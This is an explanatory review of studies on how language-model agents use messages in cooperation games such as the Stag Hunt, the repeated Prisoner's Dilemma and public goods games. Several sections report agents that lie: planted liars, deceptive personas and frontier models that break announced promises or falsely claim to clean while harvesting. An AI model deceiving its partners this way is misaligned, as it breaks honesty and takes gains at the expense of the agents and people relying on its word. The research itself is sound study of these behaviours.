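In all four games, two agents can reach the highest total welfare without communicating if both choose A. Whether selfish agents need to communicate to do so in practice depends on the game.

In Harmony, A is better whatever the partner does, so the agents don't need to communicate. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate does not change either agent's best move. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent language models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. In Snowdrift, each agent wants to do the opposite of its partner. Talking can settle which agent gives way, although each would prefer that the other did.

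The Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, since A (the stag) is the best reply to A and B (the hare) is the best reply to B. If an agent thinks its partner will hunt the stag with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $5q$ from hunting the stag and $3q+(1-q)$ from hunting the hare, so the stag is better when $q$ is above 1/3. A message can decide the outcome if it moves $q$ past 1/3.

Aumann's objection to such messages applies here. A hare hunter earns 3 if its partner hunts the stag and 1 otherwise, so it will say "stag" too, and the word carries no information. But the objection applies mainly to agents that already doubt whether the message will work, because an agent that expects its partner to believe it earns 5 by hunting the stag and only 3 by hunting hare.

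Whether a Stag Hunt player's message is credible also depends on the payoffs. If the hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, a player who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by promising to hunt stag.

Experiments with people suggest that talking helps in Stag Hunts, but not always. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) found that talking improved efficiency when both players gained from the better outcome, but had little effect otherwise, whether one player or both could announce their plans.

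### One word in a four-player Stag Hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) tested language models in a four-player Stag Hunt that avoids Aumann's objection. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise the stag hunters get nothing, while a hare is worth 3 points whatever the others do. Hunting the stag therefore gives a higher expected score only if the chance that all three others join in is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to join.

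The groups consisted of four different models: Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Without communication, none of them hunted the stag. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, the reported cooperation rate rose to 48.3%. Most settled on the word "stag", which worked better than "together" or "cooperate", probably because it names the action.

The true cooperation rate with messages was probably about twice the reported rate. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, cooperation reportedly fell from 52.2% without messages to 50.0% with them. But Madmoun and Lahlou also report that these groups, when they could send messages, earned exactly 30 points per player over three rounds, which is possible only if everyone hunted the stag every time. A later paper with Lahlou as a co-author, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), reports 96.7% for mixed groups,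 almost exactly double the original 48.3%. The original count may have treated the message as a second decision in each round.

El Mir and colleagues used the same payoffs to find out what happens when one participant is dishonest. They ran 20 games of five rounds in each condition. With no planted liar, all four agents hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then made one agent always say "stag" and hunt the hare. Group success fell to zero, as it had to, because the stag requires everyone. How the other three reacted is more informative:

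| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents hunting the stag, no planted liar | 98% | 91% | 85% |
| Other agents hunting the stag, one liar | 98% | 43% | 38% |

Many agents kept hunting the stag after seeing the lie. The honest agents averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what hunting the hare would have guaranteed them. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting the stag permanently after the first betrayal and earned 2.42 points per round, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting it and earned 0.45.

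The liar gained nothing from its message, since its hare was worth 3 points whether or not anyone believed it. In this game, a dishonest agent can lower the other players' scores by lying but can't raise its own.

Agents' doubts about the message channel can harm a group as much as a lying agent can. Group success was 5% when El Mir and colleagues told agents that each could see messages only from its two neighbours, but 100% when they hid the same messages without telling the agents. The second version's prompt also left out the number of players, which may account for part of the difference. Even when agents could see every message, success was 70% with the prompt that included this number and 100% with the one that omitted it.

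### Repairing mistakes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Repetition gives agents a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also means that a misunderstanding can lower their payoffs in later rounds. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat and chance flips 10% of their moves. After one flip they take turns defecting, and another flip can start a run of mutual defection. Over a long game, each of the four outcomes occurs in about a quarter of the rounds, and the agents average 2.25 points per round. If both kept trying to cooperate despite the flips, they would average 2.89.

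Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested whether messages help with this problem. Two copies of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, played 30 rounds with the payoffs in the table above. The researchers flipped each chosen move with 10% probability. The agents knew that unintended moves could happen, but not how long the game would last. In the open condition, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, and its partner read it before the next round. In the silent condition, they could not send messages.

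Each agent also had one of three private personas. Neutral agents had no extra instructions. Benevolent agents cared about their partner's payoff as much as their own and did not want to deceive, but would defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents cared more about their own payoff and could consider misleading their partner. Every pairing of personas played 15 times in each condition.

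In one silent game between neutral agents, an agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". One agent then returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 each had concluded that the other would not change, and both defected until the end. In an open game, two neutral agents both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could "both cooperate moving forward", and both returned to cooperation in round 18.

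This was typical of neutral agents. After mutual defection, they returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. If those rates stayed constant, an agent would take about 11 rounds to try cooperating again without messages, and four or five with them.

The messages helped because they were mostly true. Neutral agents broke 1.1% of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none, so a partner could treat an occasional defection as an accident. Deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs. Their messages were almost no help in predicting their next move, and their partners stopped cooperating with them.

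The researchers also simulated a population in which agents that earn more than average become more common. With messages, benevolent agents tended to take over and deceptive ones died out. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents could sustain itself in 26% of the simulations, each of which used a different random resampling of the games. But even with messages, the benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds.

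### Messages that steady behaviour

Messages can also change how language models play for reasons unrelated to trust. Lorè and colleagues had four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play the four games in the opening table for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. They described each game in six ways, such as a business deal or a team project, and ran 19,200 pairs in all.

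Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and less steady in five. Average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, depending on the game, because the agents mostly settled on cooperation.

The silent agents often did poorly because they switched actions mechanically. Qwen and Granite, an IBM model, switched more than 90% of the time, often with both partners moving together from A to B and back. They did this even in Harmony, where B is never worth choosing. Messages reduced switching in Harmony by 43.5 percentage points, about as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma (45.8). Harmony has no conflict to resolve, so the messages must have reduced switching in some other way, such as by interrupting a habit of alternating. A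 large gain from adding a message channel is therefore weak evidence that agents used it to build trust.

### How frontier models treat their promises

The deceptive agents in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' study lied because their instructions invited them to. Two other 2026 papers measured how often models break promises when told only to maximise their own outcome.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine frontier models what it had supposedly announced to the group and what the other players had announced, then asked for its actual move. Across six one-shot games with groups of three to five, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Many of these departures hurt nobody, such as staying home after learning that a bar would be overcrowded. Models departed from their announcements 38.4% of the time when they could gain at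 the group's expense, and 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group.

One of the games was a public goods game, in which each player has 5 tokens and can put any number into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so in a group of five a contributor gets back only 0.3 tokens for each one contributed. The models had not made the promises in this game themselves and may not have treated them as binding. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke 83% of them, the same rate as a model that never contributes, which would keep a promise only when the announced contribution is zero, or one case in six. In groups of five, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 48% and the small Qwen3-30B broke none.

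The same team let models make their own promises in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five copies of a model played ten rounds. In each round they wrote a private plan, announced a move in turn and then chose. The next table compares the public goods game with Weakest Link, in which each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own:

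| Model | Public goods: promises broken, first and last round | Public goods: payoff, first and last round | Weakest Link: promises broken | Weakest Link: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, 5% | 5.12, 5.03 | 15.3% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, 8% | 5.00, 6.07 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89%, 90% | 5.99, 5.21 | 25.0% | 2.44 |

In the public goods game, players get 5.00 each if nobody contributes and 7.50 each if everyone contributes everything. GPT-5.2's agents became honest but not cooperative, learning to announce that they would contribute little or nothing. Claude's agents also became honest, but they achieved about 43% of the possible gain from full cooperation.

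Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link fits the theory. A player who plans to make little effort gains nothing if others work harder, so it has no reason to exaggerate its planned effort. In the public goods game, every player profits from others' contributions whatever it does itself, and Claude's agents all began by lying. Shi and colleagues did not run the games without announcements, so Claude might have chosen maximum effort in Weakest Link anyway.

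The two papers report different findings on how deliberate the lies are. In the first, most of the models' explanations gave little sign that the models knew they were breaking a promise. In the second, when agents broke a promise in the public goods game, they had already stated the lie in their private plans more than 90% of the time. The difference may be due to the prompts, since agents in the second experiment were asked to plan their announcement and their move separately.

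Breaking promises can also help the group. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which earned them almost the highest possible total. But when one Llama agent played with four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 points per round while they averaged 2.62. Agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves can still do badly with partners that use announcements differently.

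### Punishing one partner or everyone

A deceptive agent does badly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because its partner can stop cooperating with it. Agents don't have that option in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' second game. In each round, four agents each choose whether to clean up pollution, which earns nothing, or to harvest apples, which the harvesters split equally. Pollution rises by 8 units per round and each cleaner removes 4, so on average two agents must clean to keep the apples growing.

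The researchers placed one agent among three of another kind. The table gives average apples per round:

| Group | Lone agent, silent | Lone agent, talking | Group total, silent | Group total, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 10.18 | 11.27 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 10.01 | 11.50 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 9.19 | 8.67 |
| 1 benevolent, 3 neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 9.38 | 8.38 |

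When agents could talk, a lone deceiver's payoff nearly doubled, while the payoff of its benevolent companions fell from 2.14 apples each to 1.38. Deceptive agents claimed to be cleaning in 43.1% of the rounds in which they harvested, and the others responded by cleaning more. A neutral newcomer to a benevolent group rarely lied, and it did much worse when the agents could talk than when they couldn't.

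Communication raised total welfare in the groups with a deceiver and lowered it in the two mixed groups without one. Honest agents sometimes cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. A deceiver prevented that waste by harvesting nearly all the time, since one harvester collects as many apples as two would share. But the deceiver took the whole gain, and the other agents in its group got fewer apples than they did without communication.

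Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two games to who benefits from cooperation. They also suggest that blame is anonymous in the larger group, but this seems less likely, because every agent could see what each of the others had done. The cleaners lacked a way to act on that knowledge without hurting each other. The options of a cheated player in the games above are as follows:

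| Game | What the cheated player can do | Effect on the cheat | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect in return | Earns 1 instead of 5 | None |
| Four-player Stag Hunt | Switch to the hare | None, still earns 3 | None while the cheat hunts the hare |
| Cleaning and harvesting | Stop cleaning | Fewer apples | Fewer apples for everyone |

Fines let players in a public goods game punish one individual, but they don't guarantee a better result. Madmoun and Lahlou let four agents contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a pool that grew by 60%, and then pay 1 token to fine another agent 3. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Over ten rounds, the higher contributions should have added about 28 tokens per player. Judging by these figures, the average player's losses from giving and receiving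 fines more than doubled, from about 73 tokens to 158.

Human groups in Ostrom's investment game did much better with fines when they had agreed on both an investment level and a scale of penalties. Announcing a contribution creates an expectation but doesn't settle how large a shortfall deserves a fine. In one of Madmoun and Lahlou's games without messages, an agent wanted to fine another for contributing 10 tokens when the rest had given 12 to 15.

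The Prisoner's Dilemma and the harvesting game also differ in several other ways, including the number of players and whether messages are private. A cleaner test would let agents in the harvesting game bar a specific player from the apples. If the lone deceiver then lost its advantage, that would be good evidence that the advantage had depended on the other agents being unable to exclude it.
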